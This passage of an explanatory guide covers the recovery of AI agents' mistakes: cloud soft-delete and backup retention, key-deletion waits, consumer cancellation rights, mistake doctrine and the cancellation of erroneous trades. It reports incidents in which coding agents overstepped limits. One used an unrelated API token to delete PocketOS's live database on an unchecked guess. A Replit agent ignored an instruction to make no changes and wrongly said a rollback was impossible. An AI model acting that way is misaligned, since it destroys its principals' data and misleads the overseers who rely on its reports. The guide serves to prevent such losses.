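|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | A deleted file or disk, for a set period | Records deleted inside a database, and often the deletion of a whole account |
| Version history | Earlier contents of a file | Versions that somebody deletes, and the deletion of a whole account |
| Snapshots | A disk or database as it was at one moment | Later changes, and everything if deleting the disk also deletes its snapshots |
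| Point-in-time recovery | A database at any moment in the covered period | Anything before somebody enabled it, and the deletion of the project that holds the log |

An agent that writes database commands can easily cause a loss that soft delete does not cover. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad reported losing bookings, customer details and financial records to a single command inside the database. Soft delete could not help because the disk itself had not been deleted, and the customer's dashboard showed no backups.

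### How long the copies last

The big providers publish their retention periods, and customers can change many of them.

| What somebody deleted | Provider | Default period | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored file | Microsoft | 7 days, if soft delete is on | 1 to 365 days |
| A stored file | Google | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off |
| Records in a database | Amazon | 7 days or 1 day, depending on how somebody created the database | Up to 35 days, or off |
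| A whole account | Amazon | 90 days | Fixed |
| A whole subscription | Microsoft | 30 to 90 days | Microsoft decides |
| A whole project | Google | 30 days | Fixed |
| An encryption key | Amazon | 30 days | 7 to 30 days |
| An encryption key | Microsoft | 90 days | 7 to 90 days |
| An encryption key | Google | 30 days | 1 to 120 days |

Agents often use the command line or an API, an interface through which programs send requests, instead of the provider's website. Some default protections are weaker for databases and storage created this way. According to *Backup retention period*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, a database created on the website keeps seven days of automatic backups by default, while one created through the API or command line keeps one day. Cloudaware, which sells cloud management software, reports that Microsoft turns on soft delete for files by default in storage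 accounts created on its website, but not in those created by command line. An agent that sets up a company's storage could therefore leave it less protected than an employee using the website would, without anyone choosing that.

Deleting a whole project can also shorten the time available for recovering its contents. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* says the owner has 30 days to restore a project, but its stored files may disappear after seven. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a Google customer named Arine restored a project after two weeks, after learning that pictures stored in it were still in use. Some of the project came back, but the storage that held the pictures did not.

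To reopen an account during Amazon's 90-day period, the customer must contact AWS support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing the account. AWS also makes accidental closure less likely. To close a standalone account, somebody must sign in to the website as the account's main user and type in the account number; it can't be done through an API request. An administrator can close a larger organisation's accounts by command, but only 10 per cent of them or ten, whichever is more, in any 30 days.

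Microsoft keeps a customer's data for 30 to 90 days after they cancel an Azure subscription, at no charge, according to a 2024 version of its *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*. A customer who deletes individual files but keeps the subscription has to pay for the retained copies.

### A forced wait for encryption keys

Companies often encrypt their stored data so that programs can read it only with the right key. Destroying the key makes every file that depends on it unreadable, including the backups, so restoring the files does not recover the data.

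Google Cloud doesn't let customers destroy keys immediately because destruction is generally irreversible, according to its *Destroy and restore key versions*. Customers schedule destruction instead, and can cancel it until the waiting period ends. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, the customer sets the waiting period when creating the key and can't change it later. The minimum is 24 hours, except for certain imported keys. An agent with full control over an existing key therefore can't remove the wait.

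AWS lets whoever schedules the deletion choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. A company can narrow that range with AWS permission rules, for example by requiring its agents to choose 30 days.

During the waiting period before deletion, the key no longer works, so programs that still need it start to fail while the company can still cancel the deletion. AWS can also send an alarm if a program tries to use the key. This makes the scheduled deletion a trial run, whereas simply delaying an action, such as holding a payment in a queue, would not reveal that the payment is a duplicate.

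Some mistakes can still go unnoticed for the whole waiting period. A program that has already unlocked its data may keep running until it next needs the key. Some keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt data and a private key that decrypts it. After the company schedules the private key for deletion, outsiders can keep encrypting files with the public key and get no error message. Nobody will be able to read those files once the private key is gone.

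A quarterly report might also not need its key until well after a 30-day wait ends. Google Cloud advises customers to disable such a key first, which they can undo at any time, and to schedule its destruction only after the report has run successfully without it.

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, but a user with a special permission can "purge" one sooner. An agent with that permission could destroy a key with two commands. Customers can prevent this by switching on purge protection, which is off by default. Once it is on, nobody can override it, not even Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*.

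### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database, as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, each published accounts of what happened.

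The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway one request that deleted the volume with the live database in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked.

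Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he writes that he didn't know it could delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens restrict where a program can act, either to a team's workspace or to a single project, so a project token that covered the live system might still have allowed the deletion.

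Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned developers that deletion through the API was permanent, but the agent said it had not read the documentation. Crane reported the loss to Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour recovery window would have been long enough.

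The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest other copy he could find was three months old. He restored that copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

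On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS has all its data back. The deletion request had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires or hardware failures. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, still describes "significant data loss", which was true of the first three days.

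Even a full recovery did not undo the disruption to the rental firms over the weekend. PocketOS also had two sets of records to deal with, the recovered database and whatever its customers had entered into the three-month-old copy since Friday. If a customer had changed a booking in the old copy, someone would have had to decide which version was right.

Railway then extended the 48-hour soft delete to volumes deleted through the API, and announced the change on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to make it easier to see what each token can access.

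### Other deletions, other outcomes

An earlier case also ended in full recovery. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was testing it and had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked because the platform had kept an earlier state of the database that the agent's command did not touch.

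Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database through the same kind of API request (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent, with no grace period. PocketOS's data had seemed just as lost, but it was recovered. Perhaps a usable copy survived only in PocketOS's case, or perhaps Railway's engineers searched harder after Crane's complaint spread online. Either way, customers cannot count on a recovery that their provider has not promised.

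In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, the developer whoszsubham (2026) reported deleting a live Railway project in June 2026 while using the command line to remove empty ones. The project held data belonging to active online shops, and the developer had configured no backups. Railway's support staff replied that deletions by command line or API were still immediate and permanent, although the company had announced seven weeks earlier that this was no longer true for volumes. They asked the storage team to check whether the disk still physically existed. The discussion closed without any report of a recovery.

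The announced protection may not have covered deleting a whole project by command line, or the support staff may have had outdated information. By August the 48-hour window applied to volumes deleted by command line and API, according to Railway's reply to a customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Meirelon had seen the deleted volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and if it then looked for a more forceful command, it might find one that skips the window.

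Whether a recovery window applies can also depend on small differences in wording, such as "delete" versus "wipe". In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply explained that Railway's 48-hour window covers deleting a volume but not wiping it, which empties the disk but leaves it in place. Wiping also removes the backups, according to Railway's *Backups*.

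### Making recovery likely

The most useful precaution is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Automatic backups often don't qualify. AWS's *Introduction to backups* explains that deleting an Amazon database also deletes its automatic backups unless the customer chooses to retain them, although manual snapshots remain. For a Railway database, Railway's guide recommends a daily export to separate storage. But if that storage belongs to the same account, a token like the one at PocketOS might also be able to delete the exports. It is safer to use a separate account and a password that lets the backup program add files but not remove them.

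A copy with a different provider also protects against the first provider's mistakes. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian pension fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that the fund would have lost everything it stored there if it had not had a backup with another company. The Pragmatic Engineer later reported that Google Cloud took Railway offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion.

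The recovery window also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. PocketOS noticed immediately because its customers' software stopped working. Nobody would notice a missing folder of last year's contracts so quickly. If the car rental company checks its archive once a month, it might not discover a deletion for 31 days. Google's default of seven days for stored files would be far too short. Amazon's maximum of 35 days for database backups would leave four days to restore the data.

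Checking more often can be cheaper than keeping copies for longer. Software could warn an employee whenever the number of stored contracts falls by more than 1 per cent in a day. Providers also send warnings, but these may not reach the right person. Google Cloud emails the user who shut down a project and the company's listed technical contacts. If an agent shut it down from its own account and the company has listed nobody, the message may go to a mailbox that no person reads. Railway's 48-hour recovery period is a particular problem at weekends, because a volume deleted at 17:00 on Friday is gone by 17:00 on Sunday.

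Finally, the company has to know that its backups work. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (2026), a Railway customer had two intact backups but could not use them, because every attempt to restore one produced a disk that never connected to the database and that Railway's software then deleted. Staff confirmed that the backups were safe and asked the customer to stop trying to restore them while engineers looked for the fault.

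Railway's guide recommends a practice run: the customer restores a copy into an empty test database, compares the number of records with the live system, and checks a few recent entries. The customer should also note how long the restore took and how old the copy was. If the copy was 20 hours old and the restore took three hours, the rental company would lose 20 hours of bookings in a similar accident and be without a working system for three hours. A practice run can't rule out a later fault, but it would show if the restore had never worked.

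### The cost of keeping deleted data

Microsoft charges the same rate for soft-deleted files as for active ones, and Google Cloud also charges for them until they expire, so the cost depends on how much a company deletes. Suppose a program creates and deletes 1,000 gigabytes of temporary files every day, and storage costs 1.5 cents per gigabyte a month, which is Railway's price for files. With a seven-day window, the company would be storing about 7,000 gigabytes of deleted files at any time, which would cost $105 a month. A 90-day window would cost $1,350 a month. If the company deleted only 10 gigabytes of contracts a month, the 90-day window would cost about 45 cents a month.

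Google Cloud therefore suggests storing temporary files separately, with soft delete turned off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned off Google's soft delete for its customers' backups, saying it was unnecessary and added a charge. Its customers can still restore data from those backups for seven days, but soft delete would also have protected the backups themselves if an agent or employee had deleted them.

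The law can also require a company to delete data for good. Under EU and UK data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company must normally respond within a month. It can refuse in some cases, for example if tax law requires it to keep an invoice. Suppose a customer of the car rental company asks for erasure on 1 March, and an employee deletes her contract the same day. If the company uses a 90-day soft-delete window on Google Cloud, a copy remains until 30 May. The company cannot remove it sooner, because it can only list or restore soft-deleted files, and shortening the window affects only later deletions.

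A company does not necessarily break the law by keeping erased data in a backup for a while. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that erasing data from backups can take time, provided that the company puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime and tells the person what will happen to it. Keeping the backup copy for seven days is easier to justify than keeping it for 90. Restoring an old backup also restores any data the company has erased since the backup was made. The company therefore needs a list of completed erasures, stored outside the backup, so that it can repeat them.

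Encryption can reduce this conflict. A company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for erasure, which also makes the copies in all its backups unreadable. If the company keeps its keys with Amazon and chooses the shortest waiting period for deletion, the key stops working immediately and is deleted within eight days. That is well within the one-month legal deadline, and it gives the company a week to cancel if its agent picked the wrong customer.

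## Which contracts and legal acts can be cancelled?

A contract normally binds both sides as soon as one accepts the other's offer, even if nobody has paid or delivered anything yet. A buyer who backs out a minute later breaks the contract and may have to compensate the seller. The seller can agree to release the buyer, but otherwise the buyer can cancel only if a statute or the contract itself gives them that right.

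An AI agent can make a binding contract that no person has read. Forty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own law. Ohio's version of the act, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms.

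UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template for national legislation from the United Nations' commission on trade law. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discounted fare after buying his ticket. According to *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. A person who wants to cancel a contract their agent made therefore needs a better ground than the agent's poor choice.

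### Fourteen days in the European Union

Consumers in the EU have an unusually broad right to cancel. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets someone who buys from a business online, by phone or by post withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The buyer does not have to prove that her agent made a mistake, or even mention that she used one.

For goods, the 14 days start when the buyer receives them. Suppose an agent orders a laptop on 1 March and it arrives on 10 March. The buyer can withdraw until 24 March. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing that she is withdrawing, although it may wait until she has sent the laptop back. She usually pays the return postage. If she has used the laptop more than she needed to test it, the shop can claim the loss in value.

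For services, the withdrawal period starts on the day of the contract. A buyer who asked for the service to begin at once and then withdraws pays for the share she has already received. If the seller never told her about the right to withdraw, she has a further 12 months. Sellers must confirm the contract in a form she can keep, such as an email, which gives her a chance to notice a purchase she didn't want. But if the agent that made the purchase also sorts her inbox, she may never see that email.

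The right has many exceptions, including:

- goods made to the buyer's specifications, such as an engraved ring
- goods that spoil quickly, and sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened
- hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure activities for a specific date
- flights, train journeys and other passenger transport
- goods and services whose price follows the financial markets
- purchases at an auction that buyers could attend in person
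- downloads that have started, if the buyer agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right, and the seller confirmed this

These exceptions cover much of what people might ask an agent to do. If an agent books a trip for the wrong week, the buyer cannot use the 14-day right to cancel the flight, hotel or rental car. If an agent buys a download and ticks the boxes to get through checkout, it probably gives up that right on the buyer's behalf at the moment of purchase.

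People who buy financial services at a distance have a separate 14-day right to cancel, extended to 30 days for personal pensions. The right excludes shares, foreign currency and other products whose price may change with the market during that period, because buyers could otherwise wait and cancel if the price fell.

EU law now also requires online sellers to make withdrawal easy. Under the rule set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, the seller's website must offer a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer enters her name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation. She then presses a second button, and the seller must acknowledge the withdrawal with its date and time. An agent that notices its mistake could use this function the same day. It could also cancel a purchase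 that the buyer wanted to keep, and she might have to pay more to buy the item again.

The rule took effect on 19 June 2026. *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that all member states had implemented it, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* says Belgium was still waiting for its national legislation, so Belgian shops may have added the withdrawal function later.

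### Three business days in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cooling-off rule gives consumers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location such as a hotel or fairground. Saturday counts as a business day, so someone who buys on a Friday normally has until midnight on Tuesday. The sale must be worth at least $25 at home or $130 at a temporary location. *§ 429.1 The Rule*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the seller to provide a cancellation form and to refund the buyer within ten business days of receiving a cancellation notice.

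The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule protects people from high-pressure salespeople. It excludes sales made entirely online, by mail or by phone, so an AI agent's purchases will almost never qualify. The US has no general right to cancel an online purchase, though some states let consumers cancel particular contracts, such as gym memberships and timeshares, and many shops accept returns voluntarily.

Federal law gives stronger protection to people who borrow against their home. Under eCFR's *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission*, they can cancel certain loans until midnight of the third business day after they have signed, received notice of the right and received the main cost disclosures. The lender may not pay out the money until that period ends, except into escrow, where a third party holds it. Because of this delay, a borrower who cancels in time has not yet spent the loan and doesn't have to find the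 money to repay it.

If the notice or the disclosures never arrive, the right to cancel can last three years. The borrower can waive it only in a genuine personal financial emergency, and everyone entitled to cancel must sign a dated statement describing the emergency. The rule prohibits printed forms for this purpose. An agent clicking through a lender's website would find it much harder to waive this right than the EU right to cancel a download. The right does not cover a loan to buy or build the home.

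### Contracts between companies

Companies rarely have these cancellation rights. The EU directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, and the FTC rule excludes most purchases that are not for personal or household use. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.23* says that a business loan carries no right to cancel, even when the owner's home secures it. Lawmakers generally expect companies to protect their own interests when they negotiate.

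A company can ask for a right to cancel in the contract. For example, it might require suppliers to give it five working days to withdraw from any order its agent places. A supplier who has to reserve stock for those five days may refuse or charge more. In England, negotiators can mark their messages "subject to contract", which normally means nothing binds either side until they sign a final agreement. This lets a company stage a deal by having the agent settle the price and delivery date before a person decides whether to sign.

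The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, is developing standard clauses with the UN commission. Its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* explains that new legislation will probably take time, and that companies could meanwhile agree in advance on how they will use automated systems to make contracts. Such an agreement suits two companies that trade every week, but is less useful for a single purchase from a large software vendor, which may not negotiate its standard terms.

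### When a mistake undoes a contract

A party without a right to cancel can sometimes escape a contract because of a mistake. Courts keep this exception narrow because the other side may have relied on the deal in good faith.

In English and Singaporean law, one side's mistake makes a contract void (treated as if it had never existed) only if the mistake concerns an important term and the other side knew about it. In 2003, a Singapore online shop listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered 1,606. The courts found that the buyers knew the price was an error, so the shop did not have to deliver.

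A mistake about the background to a deal generally does not release a party from it, even if the other side notices the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The English court held that his belief about their age was not enough to release him unless age was part of the bargain.

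In the second case, one company claimed money from another for a delay in unloading a ship. The claimant's employee agreed to a settlement believing that unloading had ended on 13 October 2006, but it had ended on 24 October. The other side's employee noticed the error and kept quiet. The High Court still enforced the settlement because the date was not one of its terms. An AI agent that misreads a date in an old email could cost the person or company it represents money in the same way.

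American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. Under section 153, a party may be able to cancel a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake made the deal materially worse for it, and it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that this doctrine could apply when an agent departs from a customer's instructions. The seller might answer that a customer who lets an agent buy without review has accepted the risk of such errors.

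The company with 20 employees whose agent ordered 60 desks would have a weak case under either approach, because the supplier received a clear order at its normal price. Its case would be stronger if the supplier had measured the office and knew that only 20 desks would fit.

### The exchange that reversed 13 trades

*Quoine v B2C2* concerned a company that reversed automated trades because it thought the price was obviously wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading company, used software that placed orders there without human involvement. The trouble developed over a week in April 2017:

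1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program had been responsible for about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market supplied, and it stopped placing new ones.
2. By 19 April few orders remained. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
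3. B2C2's software also had too few orders from which to work out a price. It fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which a director had programmed so that the software could keep running. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
4. The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price would have brought it about 12.

Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and returned the coins to their former accounts. B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that this applied to Quoine as well as to its customers. A separate risk statement on Quoine's website mentioned a power to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this had not become part of the agreement, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. It might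 have won if it had properly included that power in its terms. Stock exchanges publish rules on obviously mistaken trades for this reason.

Quoine also argued that the two customers had traded by mistake. The majority held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange was working, not about a term of the trades. The judges also considered whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the court looked at what the programmer knew between writing the software and the trades. B2C2's director had not designed the fallback price to exploit other people's errors and learned of the fault only after the trades.

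One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case, he would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something fundamental had gone wrong. His test would make it easier to undo absurd trades between machines, but it would give traders less certainty than the majority's test, because a judge might later consider their profit too large.

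The trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins to B2C2 because bitcoin had become much more expensive since the trades, and left compensation for a later hearing. Quoine was able to reverse the entries in its customers' accounts, but it still owed B2C2 compensation for doing so.

It is unclear how the majority's test in *Quoine* would apply to an agent built on a language model. Nobody programs such an agent with a particular price, and it may respond differently to the same situation twice. If only the programmer's knowledge counted, a seller could almost never show that the buyer's side knew about a pricing error. If the agent's log contained the line "this price is clearly a mistake, order now", a court might reasonably treat that as the buyer's knowledge, but the reasoning in *Quoine* does not settle whether it should.

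### Errors made when dealing with a machine

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some mistakes they make while using someone else's automated system. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, a person can avoid the effect of her error if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error, return or destroy what she received as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

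Suppose a woman types 11 instead of 1 when ordering boxes of paper, and the shop's software accepts the order without showing her a summary. Section 10 lets her cancel if she reports the error as soon as she discovers it and returns the boxes unopened. It would not let her cancel if the shop had asked her to check and confirm the quantity, as most shops do.

The section's wording covers a person's own slip while using somebody else's automated system, so it does not naturally cover a woman whose own agent typed 11. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it more broadly, as also letting people avoid transactions made by their agents. Stanford Law School raises the possibility that an agent's purchase might not be final until the user has had a chance to review it, but says the implications of these rules are largely untested. A buyer would be unwise to rely on the broader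 reading until a court adopts it.

Another part of section 10 may be more useful to companies. It applies when two parties agree on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a company and its paper supplier could agree that both will check any order more than three times the usual size. If the company's software ran its check but still sent a mistaken order for 500 boxes, and the supplier skipped a check that would have caught the mistake, the company could cancel the order.

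### Delays that the law imposes

Some legal acts cannot take effect until a waiting period has passed. American companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the competition authorities and then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. The wait gives them time to stop a merger before the companies combine their staff, factories and customer records, which are hard to separate again.

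The merger agreement already binds both companies during the 30-day wait, so a buyer that changes its mind can leave only if the agreement allows it, sometimes for a large fee. If the buyer's AI agent overstated the target's sales in a spreadsheet, the buyer may find the error before the wait ends and still have to pay the agreed price.

Public contracts have a delay that is better suited to catching mistakes. In the EU, a public body that has chosen the winner of a larger contract must tell the other bidders and generally wait at least 10 days before signing, or 15 if it did not tell them electronically. During this standstill, a losing bidder can challenge the decision. Suppose a city's agent adds up the scores wrongly and picks the second-best offer for a €3 million bus contract. The bidder that should have won receives a summary of the reasons, knows its own offer in detail and has a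 strong motive to find the error. The city can then correct the decision before signing, without breaking a contract.

### Acts with a narrow way back

A missed court deadline can end a case regardless of its merits. In 2004 a federal judge in Ohio gave a prisoner, Keith Bowles, until 27 February to appeal, three days longer than the law allowed. Bowles filed on 26 February, within the judge's deadline but after the legal one, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that he was too late.

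Holding an agent's work for approval can make a missed deadline more likely. If the agent finishes a notice of appeal at four o'clock on the last day and the lawyer who must approve it has gone home, the deadline passes before the notice is filed. It would be safer to let the agent file the notice if nobody answers by a certain hour, because a party can usually abandon an appeal later but often cannot start one after the deadline.

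Resignations are also hard to take back. Under English law, an employee who has given notice generally needs the employer's consent to withdraw it, with a limited exception for words spoken in the heat of the moment. Suppose an employee drafts a resignation letter one angry evening, and her AI agent later sends it while clearing her drafts folder. She could argue that she never decided to resign, but she would have a much better chance if she wrote to her employer promptly than if she waited until it had hired her replacement.

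Someone who settles a dispute usually gives up the right to sue over it, and cannot revive the claim after learning it was worth more. American law makes an exception for workers aged 40 or over who sign away age discrimination claims. An employer who offers such an agreement to one worker must normally give that person 21 days to consider it and seven days to revoke it after signing. If an AI agent settled an ordinary invoice dispute, its principal would have no comparable period to revoke the agreement.

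### One subscription, three buyers

Suppose an agent is asked to find photo-editing software for a one-month project. It signs up online for a year and pays 1,200 euros or dollars in advance. The software runs on the seller's website and is available immediately.

| Buyer | If the buyer notices after 5 days | If the buyer notices after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer in the EU | Can withdraw and recover about €1,184 or more | Usually too late |
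| A consumer in the US | Depends on the seller's refund policy | Depends on the seller's refund policy |
| A company in either place | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Marta, a consumer in Lisbon, presses the withdrawal button on the fifth day. If she expressly asked, through her agent, for immediate access, she owes 5/365 of the price, or €16.44. If she didn't, or the seller failed to tell her that she would have to pay for those five days, she gets the full €1,200 back. After 20 days, she can withdraw only if the seller never properly told her about this right. If she had bought the software for her work as a freelance photographer, she would not count as a consumer and would have no right to withdraw.

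Dana, the buyer in Ohio whose agent chose the wrong concert, has a weaker position. The three-day rule excludes online sales, section 10 probably does not cover her own agent's error, and a chargeback is unlikely to succeed because the software works as described. She can turn off the automatic renewal, but that only saves her next year's payment. The seller may still give her a refund to keep her goodwill.

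A company whose agent bought an annual plan it didn't want has to look for a cancellation clause in the contract. Without one, the company could argue that the contract should be undone because of a mistake, but the agent knew that the plan lasted a year, and the seller had no reason to think that the company wanted anything else. The argument would be stronger if the agent had told the seller's chatbot that it was buying a single month and the chatbot had sold it the annual plan anyway.

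The company could have avoided most of the loss by telling its agent to choose monthly plans. Suppose the same software costs €120 a month with no minimum term. A full year would cost €1,440, which is €240 more than the annual plan, but a company that noticed the mistake in the first month would lose only €120. If the company always notices that quickly and an unwanted subscription is worth nothing to it, the monthly plan is cheaper on average when the chance of a mistake is above about 18 per cent, and the annual plan is cheaper when the chance is lower.

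## Can trades, software releases and physical actions be reversed?

A duplicate payment of £4,800 stays the same size however long it goes unnoticed, but other mistakes do more harm the longer they continue. If the harm increases at a rate *r*, the total is roughly *r* × (*D* + *A*), where *D* + *A* is again the time it takes to notice the mistake and act. A trading program, a software update or a robot can do harm so fast that even a quick response comes too late.

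People can cancel some trades, withdraw updates and stop machines, but much of the harm usually remains. It helps more to limit in advance the money, computers or material that a single mistake can affect.

### Which trades can an exchange cancel?

A share trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches their orders, even though the shares and money normally change hands on the next business day. Unlike Quoine, American exchanges have rules that let them cancel a trade afterwards if its price was "clearly erroneous".

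Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* generally gives a broker 30 minutes from the trade to submit a written complaint. Only the exchange's members and their associates can file one, so an ordinary investor whose agent made the mistake has to reach a broker within that half hour. Nasdaq usually decides within another 30 minutes. It compares the trade's price with a reference price, normally the last sale price before the disputed trade, and cancels the trade only if the difference reaches a threshold.

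| Reference price or type of event | Regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The thresholds for regular hours now matter only for a minority of stocks, because most stocks have price bands that prevent trades too far from the recent price. If a stock trades at $20, for example, the bands might be $18 and $22. When the price stays at a band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that stock.

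Trades inside the bands generally stand. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2022), the exchange NYSE Arca argued that the bands could protect investors better than cancellation because they prevent bad trades. It kept cancellation for a few cases, such as when a technical fault lets a trade through outside the bands or when the bands are based on a plainly wrong price. For example, if a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, each new share should be worth about $50, so bands set around $5 would not protect investors.

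Rules that let exchanges cancel mispriced trades do not help with most of the mistakes an agent might make. Suppose an agent is meant to buy 100 shares at $60 but orders 10,000. The price is correct, so the exchange has no reason to cancel the trade. The investor has spent $600,000 instead of $6,000. She can sell the extra 9,900 shares, but if the price falls by 2 per cent first, she loses $11,880. Selling that many shares of a small company could push the price down further.

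An exchange also has to consider the other side of the trade. A dealer who sells shares to the agent may immediately buy replacements elsewhere. If the exchange cancelled only the first trade, the dealer would be left with unwanted shares. The longer the exchange waits, the more trades depend on the disputed one, which is why the deadline is short.

That deadline may be hard to meet at night. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major American exchanges are extending their hours from 6 December, mostly to serve investors overseas. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, has approved price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower band for most stocks is 20 per cent below the lower of two prices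 from earlier in the day, and the upper band is 20 per cent above the higher one.

NYSE Arca will also review overnight trades on the same basis as those in its early and late sessions, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026). Suppose an agent pays $66 at 2 a.m. for a stock that last sold at $60. That price is 10 per cent higher, which is inside the 20 per cent band but beyond the 6 per cent threshold. The exchange could therefore cancel the trade if the broker complained by 2:30, but an investor who found the mistake at breakfast would be too late. NYSE Arca also lets brokers block their orders from trading overnight, which would suit an investor who does not want an agent trading while she sleeps.

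### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

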